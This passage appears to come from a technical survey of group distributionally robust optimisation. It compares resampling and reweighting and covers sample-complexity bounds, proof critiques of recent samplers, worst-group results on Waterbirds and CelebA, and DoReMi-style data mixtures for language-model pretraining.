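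The lower bound of Soma and colleagues uses a problem with a single parameter θ between 0 and 1. Each of the first k − 1 groups has an average loss of ½ + δ(1 − θ), and the last group has ½ + δθ. The ½ is the average of a coin flip, so each observed loss is mostly noise. If all the coins are fair, the best θ is ½. If one of the first k − 1 coins instead averages ½ + δ, the best θ is 1. No single θ comes closer than δ/4 to the best worst-group loss in both cases, so greater accuracy requires determining which case holds. Telling a biased coin from a fair one takes about 1/δ² flips, and any of the k − 1 groups could have the biased coin, so the search takes about k/δ² flips.

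Soma and colleagues first claimed to match this bound without the factor of log k. Zhang and colleagues objected that the proof compared the algorithm with a q fixed in advance, whereas the most damaging q depends on the model that training produces. Soma, Gatmiry and colleagues (2022, revised 2025), in *Near-Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, keep the rate without log k only for a fixed equilibrium q, which is a much weaker guarantee. In the example with L_A = θ² and L_B = (1 − θ)², the equilibrium q is (0.5, 0.5). At θ = 0.6 the loss under that q is 0.26, only 0.01 above the best possible, but the worst-group loss is 0.36.

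When we count examples, resampling has a better guarantee than reweighting only in the learner's term, which is W² for resampling and up to kW² for reweighting. The adversary's term is of order k log k for both methods, because finding the worst group requires examples from every group. The lower bound also applies to both methods.

### When few groups can be the worst

The hard problem in the lower bound has k groups with nearly equal losses. *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization*, by Nguyen, Mehta and Guzmán, considers problems where, at every θ, at most h groups have high losses and every other group's loss is lower by at least a margin Δ. The paper calls this condition sparsity. The set of high-loss groups can change with θ.

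The algorithm first draws and stores a set of examples from each group. At every step it computes the current model's losses on the stored examples, finds the high-loss groups and runs a version of EXP3 on those groups alone. Ignoring logarithms, it needs

kn/Δ² + (W² + h)/ε²

examples, where n is the number of parameters. With k = 100, h = 5, Δ = 0.1, ε = 0.001, n = 10 and W² small, this is about 5 million, compared with 100 million for the general bound. With a million parameters, however, the first term alone is 10 billion. A second algorithm removes the dependence on n when ε is much smaller than Δ.

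Sample complexity also leaves out some of the computation here, because the algorithm evaluates the stored examples again at every step. The sparsity condition is also demanding. Wherever the worst group changes, the old and new worst groups have equal losses, so h must count both. In the two-group example h is therefore 2, and there is no saving. The paper's high-dimensional experiments found sparsity near the best model, but the theorem requires it at every θ.

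### AutoMixAlign's Theorem 3.2

Corrado and colleagues prove their theorem for the simplified, half-uniform sampler mentioned earlier. They assume losses of at most 1 and a learner whose regret is at most C√T for any sequence of tasks. Gradient descent satisfies this for linear regression with bounded data, with C = 4√2. If the adversary's step size is 1/(4k) and T is at least 64C²/ε² and at least 32k log k/ε, the stated result is that

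max over g of (1/T) Σ_t L_g(θ_t) ≤ min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ) + ε

Each round uses the average loss over the drawn task's entire dataset. For a task with 10,000 examples, one round takes 10,000 loss evaluations, so T isn't comparable with the sample complexities above.

The proof in the appendix doesn't support the stated bound. Its first step, which relates estimated losses to true ones, holds with probability 1 − δ only if T is at least 384k log(k/δ)/ε². The theorem omits this condition. With three tasks, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the condition requires about 472,000 rounds, while 32k log k/ε is about 1,050.

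The fixed step size causes a bigger problem. Only part of the adversary's regret per round shrinks as T grows. The rest is at most 4kη_q times the average loss on the drawn tasks, which equals the average loss itself when η_q = 1/(4k). The proof includes this term in its second step but drops it without explanation in the last. The half-uniform draws add to the gap, because the learner trains on s, and the loss weighted by q can be twice the loss weighted by s. The proof therefore supports only a bound of about three times the minimax loss, plus ε. For a minimax loss of 0.2, the bound is about 0.6 + ε instead of 0.2 + ε.

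The factor of three is harmless when one model can bring every task's loss to zero, as the older argument that Corrado and colleagues extend assumes. For other problems, two changes should repair the proof. A step size of order ε/k makes the remainder small, and weighting the learner's loss by q_g/s_g, which is at most 2 here, makes the learner train on q. The required number of rounds is then about (C² + k log k)/ε², so the term k log k/ε in the theorem is too small by a factor of order 1/ε.

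### Worst on average and worst now

The adversary's regret compares it with the best fixed q, which puts all its weight on the group with the highest total loss over training. A different group may be the worst at any given step. Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, separate the two by comparing these quantities, where v is the minimax loss:

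Pseudo-regret = max over g of Σ_t L_g(θ_t) − Tv

Dynamic regret = Σ_t max over g of L_g(θ_t) − Tv

Suppose θ alternates between 0.4 and 0.6 in the small example, where v = 0.25. Each group's loss alternates between 0.16 and 0.36, with an average of 0.26, so the pseudo-regret is 0.01 per step. But at every step one of the groups has a loss of 0.36, so the dynamic regret is 0.11 per step. The averaged model, θ̄ = 0.5, is optimal, although θ never equals 0.5 during training.

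The distinction also affects how fast a sampler should discount old losses. Suppose group B's loss is 0.2 above group A's for 500 steps, and then A's is 0.2 above B's. EXP3 adds up all past loss estimates, so A takes another 500 steps on average to match B's weight. If both groups keep appearing, an average that discounts old losses by 2% per step puts A ahead after about 35 steps.

### DUCB-OGD

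Zang and colleagues use this kind of average in a sampler for language-model post-training, the stage after initial training on general text. Their groups are data sources. The algorithm, DUCB-OGD, chooses a source with a discounted upper confidence bound (DUCB) and updates the model with online gradient descent (OGD). It draws from each source once and then repeats the following steps.

1. For each source g, compute an effective count N_g by adding β^j for every past draw of g, where j is the draw's age in steps and the discount factor β is slightly below 1.
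2. Compute the discounted average loss μ_g, which weights each observed loss by its β^j and divides the sum by N_g.
3. Compute a confidence radius r_g = 2√(2a ln H / N_g), where H = 1/(1 − β) is the effective memory in steps and a controls exploration. This formula is for losses between 0 and 1.
4. Draw a batch from the source with the largest μ_g + r_g.
5. Take an ordinary gradient step on that batch.

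This is resampling in which s puts all its probability on one source at each step. While a source is not drawn, its μ_g stays the same, but N_g shrinks and r_g grows until the algorithm draws from it again. The sampler stores only a few numbers per source and needs no extra model evaluations.

The theorem sets β = 1 − 1/√(kT). For three sources and 1,000 steps, H is about 55. After 50 steps without a draw, a source's N_g falls to 40% of its former value and its radius grows by 58%. The radii are large in a run this short, so if the losses stay at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 and a = 1, the worst source gets only about 44% of the draws, compared with 33% under uniform sampling.

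Zang and colleagues bound the dynamic regret by the sum of two parts. The learner's part compares the current model with the minimax model on the drawn source. It is of order 1/η + ηT, where η is the learning rate. The sampler's part compares the drawn source with the worst one. A longer memory H reduces the noise in the averages, to about √(k/H), but makes them out of date by about ηH, because the model moves by about η per step. The best H is of order k^(1/3) η^(−2/3), which makes the sampler's part η^(1/3) k^(1/3) T. Setting η = k^(−1/4) T^(−3/4) balances the two parts, and for convex losses the total is of order k^(1/4) T^(3/4), up to logarithms. This learning rate is smaller than the usual T^(−1/2) because the model has to change slowly enough for the sampler's averages to stay current.

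DUCB-OGD, which tracks the current worst source, has a weaker guarantee for the averaged model. The gap is of order (k/T)^(1/4), so reducing it to ε takes about k/ε⁴ steps, compared with about k log k/ε² for Zhang and colleagues' resampling algorithm. The DUCB-OGD theorem also allows averages that favour later models, but only slightly. At the strongest discount it covers, the first model still has about 37% of the last model's weight.

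Zang and colleagues state a lower bound of the same order, k^(1/4) T^(3/4), for the sum of the two parts and conclude that their rate is optimal up to logarithmic factors. They combine published lower bounds for the separate parts but don't construct a single problem that is hard for both. For convex losses, a simple schedule gives a smaller sum when T is large enough. It runs Zhang and colleagues' resampling algorithm for T₀ steps, then freezes the model at θ̄ and keeps drawing groups from q̄. The first T₀ steps add at most T₀ to the sum. By the regret argument, the worst-group loss of θ̄ exceeds the minimax model's loss under q̄ by at most about √(k log k/T₀), and each later step adds this difference on average. With T₀ = (k log k)^(1/3) T^(2/3), the total is of the same order as T₀, which is below k^(1/4) T^(3/4) for such T. The lower bound can therefore hold only under further restrictions,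 such as requiring the algorithm to change the model at every step.

Their lower bound also doesn't apply to algorithms with more information. An earlier method by Zang and colleagues evaluates the current model on all the examples collected so far and has a dynamic regret of order √(kT), but its computation per step keeps growing.

The version used in the experiments differs from the listed steps in three ways. It replaces the fixed radii with random bonuses so that a batch can mix sources, starts with nearly uniform sampling, and smooths the losses twice to reduce the delay of an ordinary moving average. The analysis covers the first two changes but not the double smoothing.

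### How often the worst source changes

Zang and colleagues counted how often the worst source changed in three kinds of post-training: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, direct preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on answers the model generates. The worst source is the one with the highest smoothed loss or, in reinforcement learning, the lowest smoothed reward.

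| Training | Mean changes per 1,000 steps | Range over experiments | Largest one-step change in a smoothed loss or reward, mean over runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 41 | 3 to 124 | 0.07 |
| Preference optimisation | 31 | 13 to 53 | 0.15 |
| Reinforcement learning | 20 | 0 to 32 | 0.03 |

The losses and rewards moved slowly, which supports the assumption of gradual change. The worst source switched every 24 to 50 steps on average, but this is weaker evidence that fast tracking matters, because the frequency of switches doesn't show how far apart the sources were. If two sources differ by 0.01, noise can switch their order repeatedly, and training on the wrong one does little harm. Successful group DRO also tends to bring the highest losses together, which makes switches more common.

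In a reinforcement-learning run on two sets of puzzles, Arc and Countdown, Arc began with the higher reward but later fell behind. DUCB shifted its sampling towards Arc soon after that, while EXP3 continued to favour Countdown until newer observations outweighed the older ones it had accumulated.

### Neural networks, final models and finite data

All these guarantees rely on convex losses. For a neural network, the learner may get stuck and never reach low regret, and averaging can also fail. For example, the loss (θ² − 1)² is zero at θ = −1 and θ = 1 but 1 at their average. Soma and colleagues report that their samplers also outperformed the 2019 algorithm in deep learning experiments, but the theorems don't explain this result.

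Practitioners usually keep the final model or a late checkpoint instead of the average. In the alternating example, the final model has a worst-group loss of 0.36 whichever step training stops on, although the average is optimal. Low dynamic regret is more informative about individual models, because a model from a randomly chosen step has an expected gap equal to the dynamic regret per step. The final model's gap can still be larger. Zang and colleagues evaluated final checkpoints trained with AdamW, but their theorem covers plain gradient descent.

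The theorems also assume a fresh example for every draw. On Waterbirds, a stratified method that draws one example per group at each step would use up the 56 waterbirds on land in 56 steps. Even with W = 0, Zhang and colleagues' bound on the expected gap at that point is 0.995, barely below the largest possible gap for losses between 0 and 1.

They also study groups with different numbers of available examples, n_g. One method draws each group at a rate proportional to n_g, and its error on group g is of order √(n_max)/n_g, ignoring logarithms, where n_max is the size of the largest group. Another uses stratified batches, with each group's count proportional to n_g, and its error is of order 1/n_min + 1/√n_g, where n_min is the size of the smallest group. If the largest group has 10,000 examples and the smallest has 100, these expressions give 1 and 0.11 for the smallest group. The stratified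 method does better because larger counts reduce the gradient noise, although it takes at most n_min steps. Both methods also multiply the group losses by fixed factors, so they no longer minimise the plain worst-group loss.

If training reuses its data, we can treat the dataset itself as the population and draw from it with replacement. The theorems then apply again, but they bound the worst-group loss on the training data, not on new examples. Yu, Cai and colleagues (2024) study this case in *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*. Their algorithm, ALEG, reduces gradient noise by using the fact that each group's loss is an average over a finite list of examples. It still requires convex losses, and if the model has memorised the small groups, a low worst-group loss on the training data is weak evidence of a low loss on new examples.

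## Repeated examples and networks that fit all their training data

The Waterbirds training data contain 56 images of waterbirds on land. Resampling and reweighting can both increase the influence of these images on training, but neither adds new images. If a network is large enough to memorise all 56, the extra emphasis may do little to improve its accuracy on new images of the same kind.

### Twenty-one views or a weight of 21

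The table shows what equal weight on the groups (q = 0.25 each) means for a single image, using the group sizes listed by LaBonte and colleagues. Resampling makes 4,795 draws with replacement, as many draws as the dataset has images. Reweighting makes one pass over the dataset, so s = p.

| Group | Training images | Average views of each image (resampling) or its weight (reweighting) | Chance that resampling never draws a given image |
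|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.34 | 71% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 6.5 | 0.1% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 21.4 | almost 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1.1 | 32% |

The effective training distribution gives each image a share proportional to its chance of being drawn times its weight. With finite data, this distribution covers only the 4,795 training images, rather than all possible photographs of birds. Both methods give each waterbird on land a share of about 0.45%, compared with 0.02% in ordinary training. If losses vary equally within every group, an average with these shares is as noisy as a plain average over about 650 images, however long training continues.

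Reweighting doesn't always avoid repetition, because the number of times each image is shown depends on s. The 2019 group DRO algorithm draws from each group equally often, so it also shows each image of a waterbird on land about 21 times per 4,795 draws, and then multiplies the loss by q. An adversarial sampler that took 70% of its draws from this group would show each image 60 times.

Showing the network an image 21 times differs slightly from showing it once with a weight of 21, because image training usually crops and flips an image at random each time it appears. Resampling therefore shows the network about 21 versions of each waterbird on land, while reweighting puts all the weight on one version. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step, also differs from one view to the next. This variation may make an image harder to memorise exactly, but the bird and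 background stay the same.

The model also changes between views of a repeated example. Suppose that the loss on one example is (1 − θ)², θ starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.04. Each ordinary step removes 8% of the remaining error, so 17% is left after 21 steps. A single step with a weight of 21 moves θ to 1.68, well past the minimum at 1. With a learning rate of 0.002, both methods leave about 92% of the error, so the difference matters mainly when steps are large.

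Resampling also covers less of the majority group at first. On average, it leaves about 2,480 of the 3,498 landbirds on land undrawn after 4,795 draws. After ten times as many draws, only about 110 remain undrawn. The loss of variety therefore mainly affects short training runs, unless q gives the majority group very little weight for a long time.

### How the effect of weights fades

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019), Byrd and Lipton reported that loss weights can lose their effect if training continues long enough. They trained convolutional networks to distinguish cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each and class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs, the weights and the predictions no longer had a clear relationship.

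On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. This comparison slightly overstates the agreement among the weighted models, because the 82% comes from majority votes over nine runs, which remove some of the random variation. The effect of the weights faded slowly. BERT, a language model that researchers usually fine-tune for three or four epochs, needed more than 100 epochs on a paraphrase task before its predictions settled under the more extreme weights.

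Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain the fading through margins. An example's margin measures how strongly the model favours the correct label. Suppose a classifier computes f(x) = ax + c and predicts the positive label when f(x) is above zero. The data contain a negative example at x = −1 and a positive example at x = 1, and the positive one has a weight of 21. Under the exponential loss, which resembles the usual classification loss once the model classifies an example correctly, the total is

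exp(−(a − c)) + 21 exp(−(a + c))

For any slope a, the best c is ½ log 21 ≈ 1.52, which puts the boundary between the two labels at −1.52/a. At a = 2 the boundary is at −0.76, close to the negative example. At a = 10 it is at −0.15, and at a = 100 it is at −0.015, almost halfway between the examples. Training keeps raising a because a steeper slope lowers both losses, so the weight gradually stops affecting the boundary. The halfway point is the maximum-margin boundary, the one furthest from the nearest examples.

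Xu and colleagues prove that under any fixed positive weights, a linear classifier approaches the maximum-margin boundary on separable data (data it can classify perfectly). The weights affect only the speed, and emphasising the examples nearest the boundary can make training faster. If the classes overlap, however, the weights permanently affect the solution. They prove a similar result about the size of the margin for neural networks, but only for those without bias terms and with an L2 penalty (a penalty on the squared size of the parameters) that shrinks towards zero.

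Training can take a very long time to approach the limit. In the example, gradient descent with a fixed learning rate needs about 22,000 times as many steps to reach a = 20 as to reach a = 10. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) tested this on real networks by retraining only their last layer, which is a linear classifier. Even after ten times the usual number of steps, the layer had not reached the maximum-margin solution. The margins also predicted test accuracy in each group poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53. The theory explains why weights lose influence, but it is little help in predicting how accurate a network will be on a rare group after a training run of ordinary length.

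Anything that stops the slope from growing preserves some of the weights' effect. In the example, an L2 penalty that holds the slope a at 2 keeps the boundary at −0.76, while a weaker penalty that lets a reach 10 leaves it at −0.15. Early stopping also limits the slope's growth. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty restored part of the effect, but objected that the influence of a weight then depends on a penalty chosen for other reasons. Dropout doesn't limit the size of the parameters, and it didn't restore the effect in their experiments.

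### Resampling has the same limit

Drawing the positive example 21 times as often gives, on average, the same total loss as a weight of 21, so the boundary still moves towards the midpoint. Copies of an example have the same position as the original, and the maximum-margin boundary depends only on positions. Byrd and Lipton make this point about oversampling but don't test it. Their experiments show that deleting some of the cat or dog images changes the networks' predictions, and that loss weights don't undo the change.

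*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the argument to weights that change during training, including those of group DRO. A linear model with three parameters that all start at zero shows why this holds for squared error. Suppose one example has input (1, 0, 0) and target 1, and another has input (1, 1, 0) and target 0. Every gradient step adds some multiple of these inputs to the parameters, so the third parameter stays at zero. If training fits both examples, it must therefore end at (1, −1, 0), although the weights can change the path it takes. If we delete the second example, training ends at (1, 0, 0) instead.

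The theorem concerns gradient descent on the whole dataset. The argument also covers an adversarial sampler as long as the training error goes to zero, because each sampled step also adds a multiple of a training input. *Contextures* (2025) states that the result also holds for momentum and Adam. The argument covers momentum, which only adds up past steps, but not Adam, which rescales each parameter separately and can therefore move the model in other directions.

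Zhai and colleagues confirmed the result for a linear model trained on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, fixed weights and group DRO all ended with the same parameters. For very wide networks, they proved that the weighted and unweighted models make nearly identical predictions, provided that every example's weight settles at a positive value. This condition plausibly holds for group DRO, because the adversary barely changes the weights once all the losses are close to zero. They also showed that regularisation helps only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

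### Group DRO with and without strong regularisation

The original group DRO experiments fit this account. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* fine-tuned ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on MultiNLI. CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour, and its smallest group is blond men. With standard regularisation, ordinary training classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly in every group. Group DRO performed similarly, and both methods had poor worst-group accuracy on test data. The adversary's reweighting of the groups could not improve a training loss that was already close to zero.

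The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard regularisation | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Ordinary, strong L2 penalty | 21.3 | 37.8 | not reported |
| Group DRO, strong L2 penalty | 84.6 | 86.7 | not reported |
| Ordinary, early stopping | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

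The strong penalty was 10,000 times the standard one on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. A stronger penalty did not help on MultiNLI. Regularisation without group DRO made the two image models worse, because a model that can't fit all its training data loses accuracy on the rare groups first. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ordinary training classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images correctly. Group DRO raised this to 97.5%, and most of the gain carried over to the test images.

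The regularised group DRO model still overfitted somewhat. Its accuracy on waterbirds on land was 15.4 percentage points lower on test images than on training images, compared with a drop of only 1.0 points for the largest group. The adversary sets group weights using only the training loss, so it stops raising the weight of a group that the model has memorised, even if that group's test loss is still high.

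The paper's remedy adds C/√n_g to each group's loss before the adversary compares them, where n_g is the number of examples in the group. On Waterbirds with C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss for landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy by 5.9 points on Waterbirds and 1.1 points on CelebA. At C = 4, the adjustment favoured the small groups too much. It should also work for an adversarial sampler, though the sampler would then draw the 56 images of waterbirds on land even more often.

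### Why deleting data can work better

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) gave every group equal total weight and varied the size of the model. On CelebA, the narrowest ResNet-10 had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. Wider networks fitted all the training data but had worst-group errors above 60%. Sagawa and colleagues then deleted images at random until every group was the same size as the smallest, which left 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Its average error was 11.1%, about the same as the small reweighted network's.

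They explain this by counting how many examples a network has to memorise. A large network can fit Waterbirds by using the background and memorising the 240 images in which the background is misleading, or by using the bird itself and memorising the images in which the bird is hard to recognise. If the bird's features fail on 10% of images, using the bird means memorising about 480 images, twice as many as using the background. After deletion, each group has 56 images. The background is then misleading in 112 of the 224 images, while the bird's features fail on about 22, so using the bird requires less memorisation.

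Changing the loss weights or repeating exactly the same image doesn't alter these counts, because memorising an image once is enough. Random crops might alter them, since the network then has to fit many versions of each exception, but the theory of Sagawa and colleagues doesn't cover this.

Their theorem makes the argument precise for a linear classifier with one feature for the true label, one misleading feature and many noise features it can use to memorise examples. If the misleading feature is accurate enough and fails on at most one example in 2,001, the maximum-margin classifier misclassifies at least two thirds of the worst group. In simulations, large models were no longer worse than small ones when the groups were equal in size or the misleading feature was less informative. Deletion is therefore most useful when the misleading feature predicts the label for nearly all the data.

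Deletion has the opposite effect when the model can't fit everything. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, study a linear last layer with fewer parameters than training examples. They assume two classes whose features follow bell-shaped distributions, and squared error. Let π be the rare class's share of the data and δ the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. The weight on the rare class that equalises the two error rates is

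(1 − π)/π + ((1 − π)/π − 1) × δ/(2π − δ)

With π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the usual inverse-frequency weight is 4, but the formula gives 7. If δ is above 2π, no finite weight equalises the errors.

If the class averages are four standard deviations apart, the formulas of Stromberg and colleagues give an error of about 5.5% in both classes with the weight of 7. Deleting common examples until the classes are the same size gives 9.1%, because the layer then has fewer than half as many examples to learn from. Resampling in the proportions set by this weight would have the same objective on average and should have the same advantage over deletion. Deletion helps when it changes which features a network learns, but it mostly wastes data when only a small layer is trained on top of fixed features.

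### Class balancing in long training runs

LaBonte and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of resampling, reweighting and deletion in fine-tuned networks. They balance the classes rather than the groups. In the main experiments, they fine-tune ConvNeXt-V2 Base, an image network with 88 million parameters, on Waterbirds and CelebA. They also fine-tune BERT Base, which has 109 million parameters, on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not. The groups in CivilComments depend on both this label and whether a comment mentions an identity such as a religion or gender. MultiNLI needs no correction because its classes are already balanced.

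The experiments used AdamW, a variant of Adam, with batches of 32 and three random seeds. Training lasted 100 epochs on Waterbirds and 20 on the other datasets, without early stopping, and brought the training loss to nearly zero. On CelebA this took about three times as many steps as usual.

On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose early and then collapsed in a similar way under both resampling, which draws the classes equally, and reweighting, which multiplies the rare class's loss. It ended no higher than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting on the minority group within the rare class, which on CelebA is the 1,387 blond men. If an epoch has as many draws as the dataset has images, resampling shows each of these men's images about 67 times in 20 epochs. Reweighting shows each one 20 times, with 5.7 times the weight of an image from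 the common class. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA also collapsed for networks from the Swin Transformer and ResNet families.

Deleting data from the larger class behaved differently, and the result depended on whether that class contained a small group. On CelebA, deletion removes only people who are not blond, so the share of blond men rises from 0.9% to 2.9%, and worst-group accuracy reached 74.1%. On Waterbirds, deletion cuts the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56, and worst-group accuracy fell. If all methods ran for the same number of epochs, deletion also took 30% as many steps on CelebA, which might explain part of the difference.

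LaBonte and colleagues also propose a method that deletes some of the larger class, for example until the ratio is 2:1, and then samples equally from each class in the remaining data. It had the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (81.1%) and CivilComments (77.6%). On CelebA, it reduced the collapse but did not beat deletion. The best ratio differed between datasets, so this method needs validation data.

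In 2025, Hill and colleagues repeated the comparison, balancing groups instead of classes. Resampling and reweighting again collapsed on CelebA and CivilComments, but only reweighting collapsed on MultiNLI. They suggest that reweighting puts too much weight on noisy minority examples in MultiNLI, but resampling gives those examples the same average weight, so this can't explain the difference. Gradient noise is a more likely cause. To balance the groups, reweighting has to give each example in the smallest group 44 times the weight of one in the largest. If gradients are equally large in every group, the second moment of the reweighted gradient is about 7.4 times that of the resampled one.

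Most of the damage seems to be in the last layer. On CelebA, a network trained with class weights had poor worst-group accuracy, but retraining its last layer on class-balanced held-out data raised its accuracy to match that of the best network trained on a reduced dataset. The collapsed network had evidently kept useful features.

### Short runs and long runs

LaBonte and colleagues' results seem to conflict with An and colleagues' finding that resampling generally beats reweighting. Class imbalance doesn't explain the difference, because the rare class makes up 11% of both CivilComments and An and colleagues' bank data. Training on the bank data stopped while the networks were still far from fitting it, whereas LaBonte and colleagues used a very small learning rate and trained to a loss of about 0.001.

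In the first setting, the model is still learning, and gradient noise affects how much it learns. In the second, the small learning rate limits the effect of noise, and training lasts long enough for both resampling and reweighting to fit every example. Resampling can therefore work better than reweighting while the model is still improving, but eventually lead to the same overfitting.

Translation models can overfit in this way well before training is complete. In another experiment, Li and colleagues combined their small Romanian dataset with 40 million English–French sentence pairs. At τ = 5, resampling draws each Romanian pair about 29 times as often as each French pair. The model began to overfit Romanian before it had finished learning French.

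Their remedy, Cooldown, starts at τ = 5 and switches to sampling in proportion to p halfway through training. In an eight-language translation experiment, its scores on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, matched those of constant τ = 5 on the languages with less data and were 1.5 points higher on those with the most. A similar schedule could gradually move an adversarial sampler's draws back towards p, while loss weights keep the learner's objective at q.

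Early stopping is the other remedy, and LaBonte and colleagues found that it appears to reduce the collapse if the stopping point is well chosen. Resampling can reach its best point sooner than reweighting, so each method needs its own stopping point. Stopping too soon is also a risk, because *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) proves that gradient descent can spend a long time at a solution that ignores features specific to the minority. Consistent with this, ordinary training on Waterbirds reached a worst-group accuracy of 6.7% with early stopping and 60.0% after full training.

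Moderate repetition also worked best in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026), which varied an exponent that controls how strongly its sampler favours minority groups, with 1 as the original setting. Worst-group accuracy was highest at about 1.8 on Waterbirds and 1.2 on CelebA, and fell at higher values. The best amount of repetition evidently depends on the dataset.

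*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) reports that showing selected mathematics examples more often during fine-tuning improved the results of three small language models (Phi-2, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama3.2-1B) on several mathematics tests. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a paper on a software library for data whose sources change, cites a 2024 finding that fine-tuning pretrained models on a small balanced dataset can make them much more robust than fine-tuning them on a large imbalanced one. Neither result shows whether resampling or reweighting is better for large language models. The zero-loss theory is also less relevant to models that predict text, unless they memorise it, because the same opening words can have many continuations.

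## Setting data mixtures for language models

Developers of language models train on text from many sources, such as web pages, books and code, and have to decide how much to draw from each. If each source is a group, they are choosing s. Group DRO can learn the proportions on a small model before the main training run, or adjust them while the main model trains.

### Learning the mixture on a small model

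*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) introduced a four-step method that learns the mixture proportions by reweighting and then applies them by resampling.

1. Train a small reference model in the ordinary way, usually on the dataset's existing proportions.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO. Batches sample the k sources equally, and q multiplies the losses. The adversary raises q on sources where the proxy has a high excess loss over the reference model.
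3. Average q over all the steps of the proxy's training.
4. Discard the proxy and train the large model on data drawn in these average proportions, with equal weight on every example.

The adversary uses the multiplicative update of the 2019 algorithm with a step size of 1. It computes the excess loss for each token (a word or part of a word), sets negative values to zero, and mixes 0.1% of the uniform distribution into q.

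The main experiment used The Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources. The reference and proxy models had 280 million parameters each, and the large model had 8 billion. Training the two small models took 8% as much computation as training the large one. With the learned proportions, the large model took 75,000 steps to reach the accuracy it had after 200,000 steps with the default proportions, and its final accuracy was 6.5 percentage points higher. These accuracies are averages over five tasks, mostly question answering.

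Compared with the default, the learned mixture raised the share of web pages from Common Crawl from 11% to 61% and cut the share of biomedical papers from PubMed Central from 10.7% to 0.5%. The large model's loss fell on all 22 sources, even those whose share shrank. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples of very predictable or very unpredictable text, and that extra text of medium difficulty helps with everything else.

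DoReMi also reports results on a second dataset, which has eight sources, starting from equal proportions. After the first round, the large model was about as accurate as one trained on equal proportions. The second round used a new reference model trained on the learned mixture, and it produced a mixture that matched one other researchers had tuned on the evaluation tasks. A third round barely changed the mixture.

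### Why the discarded model did worse

Xie and colleagues also compared proxy models with main models of the same size to see which method trains the better model. The table gives the loss per token on held-out text.

| Model | Training | Average loss over sources | Highest loss | Sources better than baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 million | Default proportions (baseline) | 2.32 | 2.39 | |
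| 280 million | Proxy: reweighting, changing q | 2.27 | 2.33 | 19 of 22 |
| 280 million | Main model: resampling, average q | 2.13 | 2.19 | 22 of 22 |
| 1 billion | Default proportions (baseline) | 1.87 | 1.94 | |
| 1 billion | Proxy: reweighting, changing q | 2.02 | 2.11 | 0 of 22 |
| 1 billion | Main model: resampling, average q | 1.83 | 1.92 | 19 of 22 |

Xie and colleagues suspect that reweighting hurt the proxies' performance, and suggest a resampling-based group DRO algorithm for larger proxies. The batch contents make this plausible. Sampling equally from every source gives the proxy about 23 Common Crawl examples in a batch of 512, each of which would have a weight of 13.3 at the average q. The main model's batch contains about 310 such examples, each with a weight of 1. If gradients are equally large in every source, the second moment of the proxy's gradient is about 8.5 times that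 of the main model's. Because q changes during training, the proxy's average second moment would be higher still.

Large batches average out much of this noise, so it may not explain the whole gap. The proxy also trains on one-thirteenth as much web text, regardless of how heavily each page is weighted. The two models differ in q as well as in sampling, because q changes during the proxy's training but stays fixed for the main model. Reweighting a model by the fixed average q would separate these explanations.

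The learned mixture also depended on the size of the proxy. With a proxy of 1 billion parameters, most of the extra weight went to OpenWebText2, another collection of web pages, instead of Common Crawl. For the 8-billion-parameter model, proxies of 70 million, 150 million, 280 million and 1 billion parameters led to average losses of 1.53, 1.52, 1.40 and 1.54, compared with 1.64 for the default mixture. All four mixtures improved on the default, but the largest proxy gave the smallest improvement. The results don't show whether the best mixture changes with model size or whether the largest proxy produced a worse mixture because it had trained badly.

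### What the reference model decides

Excess loss is a model's loss minus that of a well-trained reference model, and it estimates how much the model can still improve. Suppose a model has losses of 0.60 and 0.40 on two tasks, and the reference has 0.55 and 0.20. The first task has the higher loss, but the second has more room for improvement, with an excess loss of 0.20 against 0.05. In DoReMi's tests, excess loss worked better than either the proxy model's loss or the reference model's loss alone.

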